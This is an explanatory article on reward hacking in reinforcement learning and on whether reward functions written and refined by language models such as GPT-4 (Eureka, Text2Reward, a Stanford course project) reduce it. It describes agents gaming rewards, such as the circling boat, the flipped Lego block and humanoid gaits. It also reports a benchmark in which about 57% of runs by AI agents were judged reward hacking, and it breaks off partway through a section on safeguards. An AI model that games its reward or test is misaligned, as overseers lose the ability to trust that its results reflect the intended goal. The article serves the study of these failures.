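# Can reward functions written by language models avoid reward hacking?

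## What a reward function is and how an agent games one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulation of a robot, and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, nowadays usually a few lines of Python code.

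Engineers have mostly written that rule themselves. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to write it. A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task, then revise it after reading a summary of how training went. The researchers mostly wanted agents that succeed at more tasks. Most of the experiments were not designed to test whether this process also reduces reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designer wanted.

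### Learning from reward

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves about a 4-by-4 grid for 200 time steps, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. The agent is hungry on any step that does not immediately follow a meal, and the aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

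The agent's state consists of its square on the grid, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule. At first the agent acts more or less at random, and the learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. One run from start to finish is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for a little less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes towards the policy with the highest expected return. Because the return is a sum, a small reward that the agent can collect two hundred times may outweigh a large one that it can collect once.

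The obvious reward for this task is 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 for every other step. Rewards given only for success are called sparse. They are easy to write but hard to learn from, because every trajectory scores zero until the agent happens to drink, cross the grid and eat, and until then no action looks better than another. The same difficulty arises when the agent is a language model. The state is then the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward in this setting as typically zero until the answer is complete.

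Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. A reward function that gives rewards frequently is called dense. A shaped reward for Hungry Thirsty might subtract 0.05 for each step the agent spends hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for each step it spends hungry and not thirsty, so drinking improves its reward even before it has ever eaten.

Shaping is safe if it gives every state a score Φ and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. Over a long run these additions cancel and leave a constant that depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this form also preserves the whole ranking of behaviours from the same starting point. Improvised shaping rarely has this form and can change which behaviour earns the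 most reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the designer wanted. It is possible because a reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and the two can differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, a boat race. People who play the game CoastRunners understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets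 again and again, timing its movement to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this to bad shaping, because the rewards for targets along the track changed the best policy from racing to circling. With a bonus of the safe form above, a lap that ended where it began would have brought no lasting gain. In another of their cases, the fault lay in the description of the finished task rather than in shaping. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. The reward left out that the red block should be the right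 way up and sitting on the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a weaker learning algorithm might never have found such a trick, so a slightly wrong reward can become more harmful as algorithms improve.

Recent systems still game their rewards. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and its judges classified about 57% of the runs as reward hacking.

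### What does not count as hacking

A hacking agent and an agent that fails to learn both fail at the task, but the hacking agent earns a lot of reward while the other earns little. Someone who looks only at the success rate cannot tell them apart.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds two conditions so that the term doesn't cover every disappointing result. First, the reward must have been a reasonable proxy to begin with. An agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would do terribly, but that would hardly be hacking. Second, the agent must perform below some threshold, because a mediocre agent is not necessarily a hacking one. The paper bases both conditions on a "base policy", some ordinary way of behaving. In its traffic example, average speed is a fair proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive the way people drive. Hacking occurs when training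 on speed leaves commuters worse off than ordinary driving would. This definition works well where an ordinary way of behaving exists. A simulated robot hand that starts from random twitching does not offer much of a baseline, so such cases have to rely on the plain definition.

Unsafe behaviour that the reward function doesn't cover is a separate problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls it a negative side effect and gives the example of a robot that moves a box across a room, as asked, and knocks over a vase on the way. The robot did the job it was rewarded for, but the reward function had no term for the vase. The distinction is useful because fixing a hackable reward means correcting an existing term, while preventing a side effect means adding a missing one. It is not perfectly sharp, since the designer would have said, if asked, that the vase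 mattered too.

An agent can also tamper with the machinery that produces its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. It would be tampering if it rewrote the program that counts the diamonds. The paper's definition also covers interference with the information that reaches the program, but excludes gaming a reward function that stays intact. Usage varies a good deal. Amodei and colleagues' example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot that disables its vision so that it sees no mess, would be tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats tampering as one form of hacking. Tampering is hardly a concern for an agent inside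 a sealed simulator, because it can't reach the code that scores it.

### How well people write rewards

The case for having language models write reward functions starts from how badly people write them. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), who built *Eureka*, the best-known system for generating rewards, cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their rewards sub-optimal. That number may be slightly high, because four of the 24 said they had seen no sub-optimal behaviour after training, which would make it 83%. Seven respondents had changed a reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole in it, but more of them, thirteen, had changed one because the agent had stopped improving at an unsatisfactory level.

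Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They had to choose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. Even so, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one for at least one placement of food and water. Although the sparse reward would have worked, 97% shaped their rewards. The usual mistake was to score how good each state is and forget that the agent adds up the scores at every step. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which both seem sensible. But the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink without ever eating, which collects 0.3 at every step, up to 60 over the 200 steps.

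Spending more effort on a reward function does not reliably improve it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), practitioners tuned eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Those without special help adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other group saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of landings, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the result suggests that people tune rewards poorly partly because they lack feedback.

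Language models seemed promising for specifying rewards because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people want from boats, blocks and robots. In 2016, OpenAI's post on the boat race had suggested inferring a "common sense" reward function from many similar games, which would put finishing the race first. The post also warned that this inference could itself be faulty. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using a language model. Users described a goal in plain words or with a few examples, and GPT-3 judged during training whether the agent's behaviour met it, so the language model was itself the reward function. A model can instead write the reward as code, an approach that *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) lists separately. A person can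 read the code and spot a suspicious term before training starts. A language model can also revise it in seconds and do the tedious part of trial and error without anyone watching.

### The reward, the score and the goal

Whether revision reduces hacking depends on what guides it, so it helps to distinguish three layers. The generated reward, R, is the code used to train the agent. The fitness score, F, is a separate measure used to evaluate the trained agent. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not any score captures it. Ma and colleagues define reward design using only R and F, as finding the R that trains the agent with the highest F. The designer can submit a trained agent to get its F score.

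| Task | Reward R | Fitness score F | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry Thirsty | Four numbers chosen by the designer | Steps spent not hungry | Spend as many steps as possible not hungry |
| Boat race | Points for hitting targets | The same points | Finish quickly, ahead of the others |
| Lunar Lander | Weighted sum of eight features | Share of landings with at least one leg on the pad | The landings an expert prefers |

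In Hungry Thirsty, F and the goal are the same, so any reward that raises F serves the goal. In the boat race, F was the same as R, and the benchmark score was excellent while the boat went in circles. Lunar Lander is closer to the usual situation, where F only partly matches the goal, because a touchdown with one leg on the pad scores the same as a perfect one.

The claim under test is that rewriting R using F reduces the gap between the reward and the intended goal. The loop can directly bring R closer to F, which closes most of that gap if F is a good measure of the goal. But if F has a loophole of its own, the loop will favour rewards that train agents to use it.

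### What would count as evidence

A test of the claim has to measure both an agent's reward under R and, independently, how well the same agent achieves the goal. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains a simple example. A language model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. When there is a hint, the proxy reward is given for the hinted answer, while the true reward is always given for the correct one. If the proxy reward rises during training and the true reward does not, the model is hacking. A rise in task success after the reward function is refined is weaker evidence of hacking, because the old reward may have had a loophole or may only have been hard to learn from. The survey answers above suggest that the second explanation is at least as likely.

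The refined reward also needs to be compared with a one-shot reward from the same language model, because the refined reward's performance may come from the model's first guess and not from the refinement. It needs to be compared with a reward written by a competent person too, since that is what the method would replace.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. If a loop trains fifty agents and keeps the best, the one-shot method should also get to generate fifty rewards and keep the best, because otherwise the loop has more chances to get lucky. Both methods should use the same learning algorithm and settings, and preferably be compared under more than one such setup, because a reward that works well with one algorithm can be useless with another. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by the performance of the agents they produced, changing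 the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 left almost no correlation between the two rankings.

Finally, each reward needs several training runs from different random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the chance events in a run. One of Booth and colleagues' rewards scored 232,055 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another, averaged over ten runs each. They had chosen it because the contrast was so large. Over 30 fresh runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still far apart but much less extreme. A refinement loop that keeps the highest-scoring reward selects in the same way, so that reward's score is likely to be too high, and training the agent again would give a fairer estimate.

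## Eureka: rewards rewritten until agents score well in simulation

Ma and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA and three universities, released Eureka in October 2023. GPT-4 writes reward functions for a simulated robot, agents train on them, and GPT-4 then rewrites the most successful one. Agents trained on the final rewards usually performed better than agents trained on rewards written by experts. The paper offers only indirect evidence on whether the final rewards were also harder to game.

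### Templates before code

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, published four months earlier, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of reward terms by hand and used GPT-4 only to set their targets and weights. Each term measured the gap between some quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, and its target value. One prompt had GPT-4 turn an instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template, and a second had it turn that description into code that set the targets and weights. The total reward was minus the weighted sum of the gaps, and a planning program searched for movements that maximized it, without any training. The system managed 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a hand, against 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made movements.

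A fixed menu limits how wrong a reward can go because the model cannot write a faulty formula, but the model can still leave out terms the task needs. Without the template step, GPT-4 often included a reward for the drawer being open and omitted one for the hand approaching the handle. The planner also found fast, acrobatic movements that real hardware could not perform, so Yu and colleagues added a term for steady motion before trying the method on a physical robot. Someone has to prepare a new template for each type of robot.

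In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write the whole reward as code instead of choosing from preset options. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as agents trained on expert-written ones, or better. To refine the reward, GPT-4 relied on comments from a person who watched videos of the trained agent, because an agent may reach the goal "in unintended ways". A reward can also improve a score by rewarding fewer steps. For a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the last stage of the expert's reward, in which the robot steadies the door, and the agent learned faster than with the expert's version.

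### The loop, step by step

Eureka also uses free-form code, but it replaces the person with a score. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, such as positions and speeds, but not any existing reward. The rest of the prompt is generic and asks for a Python function that returns the total reward and the value of each component.

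GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. An agent then trains once on each working candidate with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Eureka ranks the trained agents by the fitness score F and keeps only the reward that trained the best one.

Ma and colleagues call the next step reward reflection. A script records the value of every reward component, and of F, at regular points during the winning agent's training, and pastes these numbers into the prompt with advice on how to use them: GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and shrink any component that is much larger than the others. If a component hardly changes during training, the agent is not managing to improve it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or discard it. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates based on the winner.

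Each search lasts five rounds, and each task gets five searches from scratch, so Eureka can train up to 400 agents per task. It returns the reward with the highest F from any round. Ma and colleagues then trained five new agents on that reward and averaged the highest F that each agent reached at any of ten checkpoints.

Eureka's search is greedy, as *REvolve* (2024) points out, because it keeps only the latest winner. Many later systems change the search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one that combines components from different archived rewards, and another that starts each new agent from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one to save training time. Eureka is still a common baseline. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), for example, compares a new method against it and four other automated searches.

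### One edit in detail

A simulated robot hand called ShadowHand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Each time it succeeds, it gets a new target, and F counts consecutive successes. One of GPT-4's early rewards had a single component, which grew as the object approached the target. In the training report, this component rose from 0.03 to about 0.3 and stayed there, while F climbed from 0 to a peak of 9.29. GPT-4 judged the component mostly adequate and proposed adding a penalty for spinning the object too fast, to encourage stable movement. The next agent's F peaked at 10.43.

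The printed code does not do what GPT-4 described. For a spinning speed ω above the threshold of 5, the penalty is exp(−10(ω − 5)). It is close to 1 just above the threshold and shrinks as the speed goes up, to about 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6. An object spinning wildly therefore gets almost no penalty, while one spinning slightly too fast gets a penalty larger than what the orientation component usually adds. F still rose by 12%, and the loop accepted the edit because of that score. With one training run for each version, the gain may be luck, or the penalty may have helped for some reason nobody intended.

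The paper's main example of editing comes from the same task and includes a more reassuring change. GPT-4's first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so an agent could have raised its reward by holding its fingers away from the object. The revised version uses exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when a finger touches the object. Ma and colleagues present this as a change to a component's mathematical form and don't comment on the original plus sign, but the change removed a way to hack the reward, whether or not any agent had used it. The same revision added the upside-down speed penalty.

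### Results against expert rewards

The 29 tasks use 10 types of robot. Nine tasks come with the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The other 20 form the Dexterity benchmark and require two robot hands, for example to open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. Both sets came out around or after GPT-4's training data cutoff, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised good rewards for them. The benchmarks' designers wrote the rewards used for comparison.

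According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. The same count appears in the body of the paper (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks), but there it covers tasks where Eureka did better than the human reward or about as well, so the 83% seems to include ties.

The other headline number is an average normalised improvement of 52%. For each task, the normalised score is

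(F with the generated reward − F with the sparse reward) / |F with the human reward − F with the sparse reward|

where the sparse reward is F itself, used directly for training. A score of 1 means that the generated reward helped as much as the human one. The average over the 29 tasks was 1.52, after Ma and colleagues had limited each score to between 0 and 3. The upper limit matters, because one generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 and would have dominated the average.

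Ma and colleagues kept learning algorithm settings that had been tuned for the human rewards, which favoured those rewards in the comparison. But Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task and choose among them using F, the same measure that later appeared in the results. The five fresh training runs protect against a mediocre reward looking good because it happened to train one good agent, but not against a flaw in F.

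In the same tests, Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complex ones, even though Ma and colleagues built its menu partly from the components of the human rewards. It also did worse than Eureka's first round, when both methods had tried the same number of rewards, so part of Eureka's advantage comes from free-form code rather than refinement.

Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, test the refinement itself. In the first, GPT-4 received only the values of F during training, without the report on the components. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was larger on tasks with more variables. The report evidently helped GPT-4 write better rewards, which is the paper's best evidence that refinement adds something beyond drawing many samples.

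The second ablation compared two rounds of Eureka, which produce 32 rewards, with 32 first attempts that were never rewritten. The first attempts did worse on both sets of tasks. However, the comparison stops at 32 rewards, while a full search uses 80 and the full method 400. Independent attempts may also lack variety. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that some pairs of Eureka's samples for a simulated ant differed in little more than variable names. Sampling that avoided such duplicates would have been a stronger baseline.

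Nearly all of these results come from one simulator and one learning algorithm. The exception is a humanoid in a different simulator, which reached a speed of 7.68 with the generated reward and 5.92 with the human-written one. Most tests on physical robots used a follow-up system, DrEureka, and some rewards that had worked in simulation failed on the robots.

### What choosing by F does to hacking

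If an agent learns to earn a high generated reward by shaking the object in place, its F will be low, so Eureka will probably select one of the other 15 candidates and discard the exploitable reward. This selection protects against every form of hacking that lowers F, even if nobody notices or understands the trick. It doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgment, which the speed penalty above gives reason to doubt.

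But a trick that leaves F unchanged can survive, and one that raises F is likely to win. How much that matters depends on what each F measures, and several of the paper's score only part of the task:

| Task | Description given to GPT-4 | What F measures | What F ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Run as fast as possible | Progress towards a distant target | How the humanoid moves |
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour the water from one into the other | Whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket | Whether any water comes out |
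| Bottle cap | Hold the bottle in one hand and open the cap with the other, without letting the cap fall | Whether the cap is more than 0.03 away from its starting position on the bottle | What happens to the cap afterwards |

For a task called DoorOpenInward, the description and the score even seem to conflict. GPT-4 was told that an open door has to be closed, but F is 1 when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, presumably because the door is open. In such cases the loop follows F.

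Ma and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. They report F for the trained agents, but not whether any agent earned a high generated reward while failing at the task. The training reports contain the right kind of data, since they list reward components and F side by side. But the advice in the prompt covers components that an agent can't learn from or that outweigh the rest, and not the typical sign of hacking, a component that keeps rising while F does not. The reports also contain only numbers. *RDA* (2026), which reran Eureka with GPT-5 as a baseline, replaced them with an analysis of the agent's visible behavior, to give the model information about how an attempt failed.

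In one experiment, Ma and colleagues started the loop from a human reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. In the kettle task, the human reward's component for bringing the spout to the bucket switched on only when the fingers of both hands were close to the handles, within a combined distance of 0.7 for each hand. Once on, the component was negative unless the spout was within 0.25 of the bucket, so an agent could lose reward by moving its second hand into place. In the training report, included in the appendix, the left hand's combined distance hovered around 0.85, just outside the limit, and success stayed at practically zero. GPT-4's revision made the component positive up to a distance of 0.5 and gave it five times the weight. The success rate rose from 11% with the human reward to 91%.

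Refinement may have removed a loophole here. The agent's behaviour fits that explanation, but the distances are averages over many copies of the simulation, and the task may instead have been hard to learn with such a weak component. GPT-4 gave the second explanation, that the component was too small. Its fix would have worked for either problem, so the jump in success doesn't show which one occurred.

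The way the paper scores agents can also hide hacking. Each result is the highest F over ten checkpoints, so an agent that starts to game its reward late in training is still scored on its earlier success. The appendix has a possible example, again with a human reward, in a task where two hands pass an object from one palm to the other. The agent's success rate peaked at 33%, which is the figure the paper reports, and had dropped to 3% by the last checkpoint. Over the same period, the average distance between the object and its goal, which the agent was rewarded for reducing, kept shrinking slightly or held steady. Hacking would produce this pattern, but a single noisy run is weak evidence. The paper scores all methods this way, so the comparison between them is fair, but the scores don't show how many agents ended up worse than their best.

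### Rewards that disagree with the experts

To check whether GPT-4 was just reproducing familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues measured how closely its rewards correlated with the human ones on the nine Isaac tasks. They recorded every step of an agent's training on a generated reward and calculated what the human reward would have been at each step. A correlation of 1 means the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Most of the generated rewards correlated weakly with the human ones but trained better agents, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative. One ShadowHand reward had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, and the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30.

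Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of originality. They think people write poor rewards for difficult tasks, so GPT-4 can find better ones, including some that go against human intuition. That fits both the record of human reward design and the kettle example.

A less flattering explanation for the disagreement between generated and human rewards is that the generated ones may leave out parts of the intended goal that F doesn't measure. Human rewards often include these parts. The simulator's settings for the humanoid, for instance, include weights for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for using energy and pushing joints to their limits. Dropping these terms may well raise F, because the agent no longer gives up any speed for them.

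The code of the ShadowHand reward with the negative correlation suggests a third possibility, that some of these rewards contain mistakes. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing the signs of all four describes the same orientation. GPT-4's reward multiplies the object's four numbers by the target's and adds up the products. The sum is 1 or −1 when the object is in the target orientation, depending on the signs, and 0 when the object is half a turn away. The next line of code is supposed to bring this number into the range from 0 to 1, according to its comment, but it doesn't. The orientation component is about 1.65 when the sum is −1, and exactly 1 when the sum is 1 or 0. So when the sum is 1, a perfectly placed object earns no more for its orientation than one half a turn away. The agent trained on this reward still beat the human benchmark. The formula probably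 gave the learning algorithm enough guidance despite the error, rather than introducing a new design principle, and the search kept it because the search selects rewards only by F.

The correlation alone doesn't show which of these readings is right. It reflects only the situations that one agent encountered during training, and it measures only linear agreement. Two rewards that rank every situation the same way can therefore have a correlation near zero, though not a negative one. A better test would train an agent on each reward and ask people who don't know F which agent behaves as they want.

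### The humanoid that people preferred

Ma and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind on one task, the humanoid. They write that F "may not fully align with human intent" and that for some goals no F exists. So they removed F from the loop and replaced the training report with comments from a person who watched the result. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16.

The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised wasted energy, overextended joints and falling. The agent learned to move forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The agent then alternated its legs but waddled with its body close to the floor. GPT-4 added a penalty for a low torso and a bonus for height, and the agent hopped on one foot. In the fourth version, GPT-4 penalised uneven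 use of the legs but removed the low-torso penalty without mentioning it, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

Each of these gaits earned reward without being what the person wanted. They are the paper's clearest examples of reward hacking and of refinement fixing it. A human observer found every problem. F would not have revealed them, because it measures only forward progress, and a fast enough squat jump would have scored well.

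Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained on the best reward from the ordinary loop. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper gives the exact figures:

| How GPT-4 refined the reward | Forward speed | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| With F and the training report | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
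| With human comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

Three quarters of the students preferred the humanoid that was 26% slower. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The study compared only one pair of agents, so it is stronger evidence about these two gaits than about the two methods in general. The faster humanoid did what the task description asked, which was to run as fast as possible, so it isn't a clear case of reward hacking. The students seem to have valued a steadier way of running, which was not in the description or measured by F. In this pair, most students preferred the agent with the lower F, and further refinement against the same F would not have corrected that.

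Ma and colleagues list the need for F as a limitation of their method, and give running "in a stable gait" as an example of a behavior that is hard to express as a formula. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes the same criticism more sharply, saying that Eureka automates the refinement of a reward but somebody else has to define good performance.

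## A simulated robot arm: one-shot rewards against refined rewards

Two Stanford students, Zichen Yuan and Sophia Huang, measured how closely an agent's reward tracks its success, which Ma and colleagues had not done. For a course project, listed in Stanford's *cs224r final projects* as *Physics-Blind Reward Hacking*, they trained a simulated robot arm on one-shot rewards and on refined ones.

The footer of their report gives the year as 2025, but the project dates from June 2026. The report cites Shihab (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, which first appeared in July 2025, after that year's spring course. The project's mentor was a teaching assistant on the 2026 course, and Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a final report deadline of 8 June 2026.

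Yuan and Huang found less reward hacking than they expected. Their one clear case was a one-shot reward for sliding a puck, and refining the reward seemed to fix it.

### The two tasks

In the pick-and-place task, the arm has to grip a block and move it to a target, either on the table or in the air above it. In the sliding task, it has to hit a puck so that it slides across a slippery table and stops at a target. According to Farama Foundation's *Slide*, the simulator's documentation for this task, the target is out of the arm's reach, so the arm can't push the puck all the way there. The puck counts as being at the target when it is less than 5 cm away. An episode lasts 50 steps, and each action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* gives the same distance and episode length for the block.

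For the one-shot rewards, Yuan and Huang gave GPT-4o a description of the task and the available variables, and used its code unchanged. For the refined rewards, they followed the Eureka loop and did a full training run with the best-performing reward. They don't report how many rounds the loop ran or include the refined code.

The agents trained for up to 500,000 steps with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, combined with hindsight experience replay. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced this technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) for tasks in which success is rare. The technique stores each episode a second time as if the target had been wherever the object ended up, so a miss becomes an example of how to hit another target.

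Yuan and Huang then tested each agent over 100 episodes. They report one number per setting and mention neither random seeds nor repeated training runs, so each result probably comes from a single agent. They acknowledge that they used only two tasks, worked only in simulation, and measured safety by the arm's commands rather than by forces or collisions.

### A reward with no bonus for success

Let d be the distance in metres between the object and its target. GPT-4o's one-shot reward for pick-and-place was

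r = 1 if d < 0.05, and r = −d otherwise.

Its one-shot reward for sliding was

r = −d − 0.01‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the size of the action, the square root of the sum of its four squared numbers. The simulator already comes with a dense reward of −d, so GPT-4o had added only a small charge for large movements. The largest possible action has size 2, which makes the charge at most 0.02 per step.

A puck at rest 4 cm from the target counts as a success, while one 6 cm away counts as a failure. Without the movement penalty, the sliding reward is −0.04 per step for the success and −0.06 for the failure, a difference of 0.02. The pick-and-place formula would give 1 and −0.06, a difference about fifty times as large.

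Because the gap is so small, the sliding reward can rank two imperfect policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy always leaves the puck 6 cm from the target, while another puts it exactly on the target in 60% of attempts and misses by 20 cm in the rest. The second policy's average miss is 8 cm, so once the pucks have stopped, the policy that never succeeds earns more reward than the one that usually does. Perfect aim would still earn the most, so this flaw only matters for an agent that can't yet aim precisely. In the boat race, by contrast, the behaviour with the highest score was the wrong one.

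### What refinement changed

Yuan and Huang defined reward alignment as the correlation, across test episodes, between an episode's total reward and its success, coded as 1 or 0. They also measured rough movement by counting actions whose size exceeded a threshold and jerks, which are changes between consecutive actions that exceeded another threshold.

| Task | Reward | Success | Reward–success correlation | Oversized actions | Jerks |
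|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | One-shot | 14% | 0.28 | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Sliding | Refined | 64% | 0.87 | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Pick-and-place | One-shot | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Pick-and-place | Refined | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |

The rise from 14% to 64% is far too large to come from the choice of test episodes. For pick-and-place, that choice alone would make two equally good agents differ by 15 points or more about 3% of the time. But these calculations leave out random variation between training runs, which may well be larger and can't be estimated from a single agent per reward.

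Refinement reduced oversized actions on both tasks but made jerks more common on the sliding task. Neither one-shot reward has a term for jerks, so by the earlier distinction the jerks are a side effect rather than reward hacking. Yuan and Huang similarly treat hacking, failure to learn and unsafe movement as three different problems.

They conclude that the loop repaired the reward itself and "largely eliminated misaligned high-reward behaviors". The main support for this is the sliding results, which also fit other explanations.

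### Exploitation or poor learning

If the sliding agent was exploiting its one-shot reward, it was collecting nearly full reward for near misses. But it may instead have learned badly, and the correlation could then be low because the reward varied for reasons that had little to do with success.

One such reason is the puck's starting distance from the target, which changes from episode to episode. Suppose the target is 20 cm away, and the puck approaches it steadily for 20 steps and stops 6 cm short. The distances add up to a total reward of −4.4. In another episode the target is 40 cm away, and the puck again approaches steadily for 20 steps but stops 4 cm short. The total is −5.6, so the successful episode earned less reward than the failed one. Even an agent with no tendency to exploit anything would produce many such pairs.

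Earlier work on the same simulated arm makes poor learning quite plausible. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on distance for pushing, sliding and pick-and-place. Their agents solved none of the three tasks, with or without hindsight replay, and some learned not to touch the box at all. They suggest that the agents failed because a distance reward differs a lot from the test for success, and because it discourages exploration by punishing an agent for moving the object the wrong way.

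In Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, agents with hindsight replay did learn from distance rewards, though they learned better from sparse ones. Those agents trained for much longer, with 4.75 million steps on pick-and-place and four times as many rounds of training on sliding. They used an older algorithm, so the training lengths are not directly comparable, but 500,000 steps may have been too few for a reward that is hard to learn from.

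On the other hand, Yuan and Huang's training curves for sliding show several rewards rising by similar amounts while the success rates end up far apart. Reward hacking could produce this pattern, but so could an agent halfway through learning to aim, because its average miss shrinks well before many pucks stop within 5 cm of the target.

The report doesn't give the distances at which the failed pucks stopped, which would help to tell the two explanations apart. A cluster just outside 5 cm would suggest that the missing bonus was the cause, while pucks left near their starting positions would suggest poor learning.

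The increase in correlation from 0.28 to 0.87 is also hard to interpret, because the reward and the agent changed together. If GPT-4o's revision added a bonus for success, total reward would track success more closely even if the agent behaved as before. Scoring the same set of episodes with both reward functions would have shown how much of the increase came from the revised reward.

### Three safeguards

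Yuan and Huang also tested three ways of making a generated reward harder to game.

The first was an ensemble. GPT-4o wrote three rewards independently, and at each step the agent received the lowest of the three:

r_ens(s, a) = min(r₁(s, a), r₂(s, a), r₃(s, a)),

where s is the state and a the action. A trick that exploits a flaw in one reward function is unlikely to score well on the other two.

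The second was a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which they had trained on the sparse reward. The agent maximised

E[Σ rₜ] − β · D_KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ)).

The first term is the expected total reward. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the agent's policy π and the reference policy π_ref choose actions with the same probabilities, and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

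The third was a set of physics penalties:

r_safe = r − λ Σ pᵢ, with pᵢ = max(0, vᵢ − τᵢ)².

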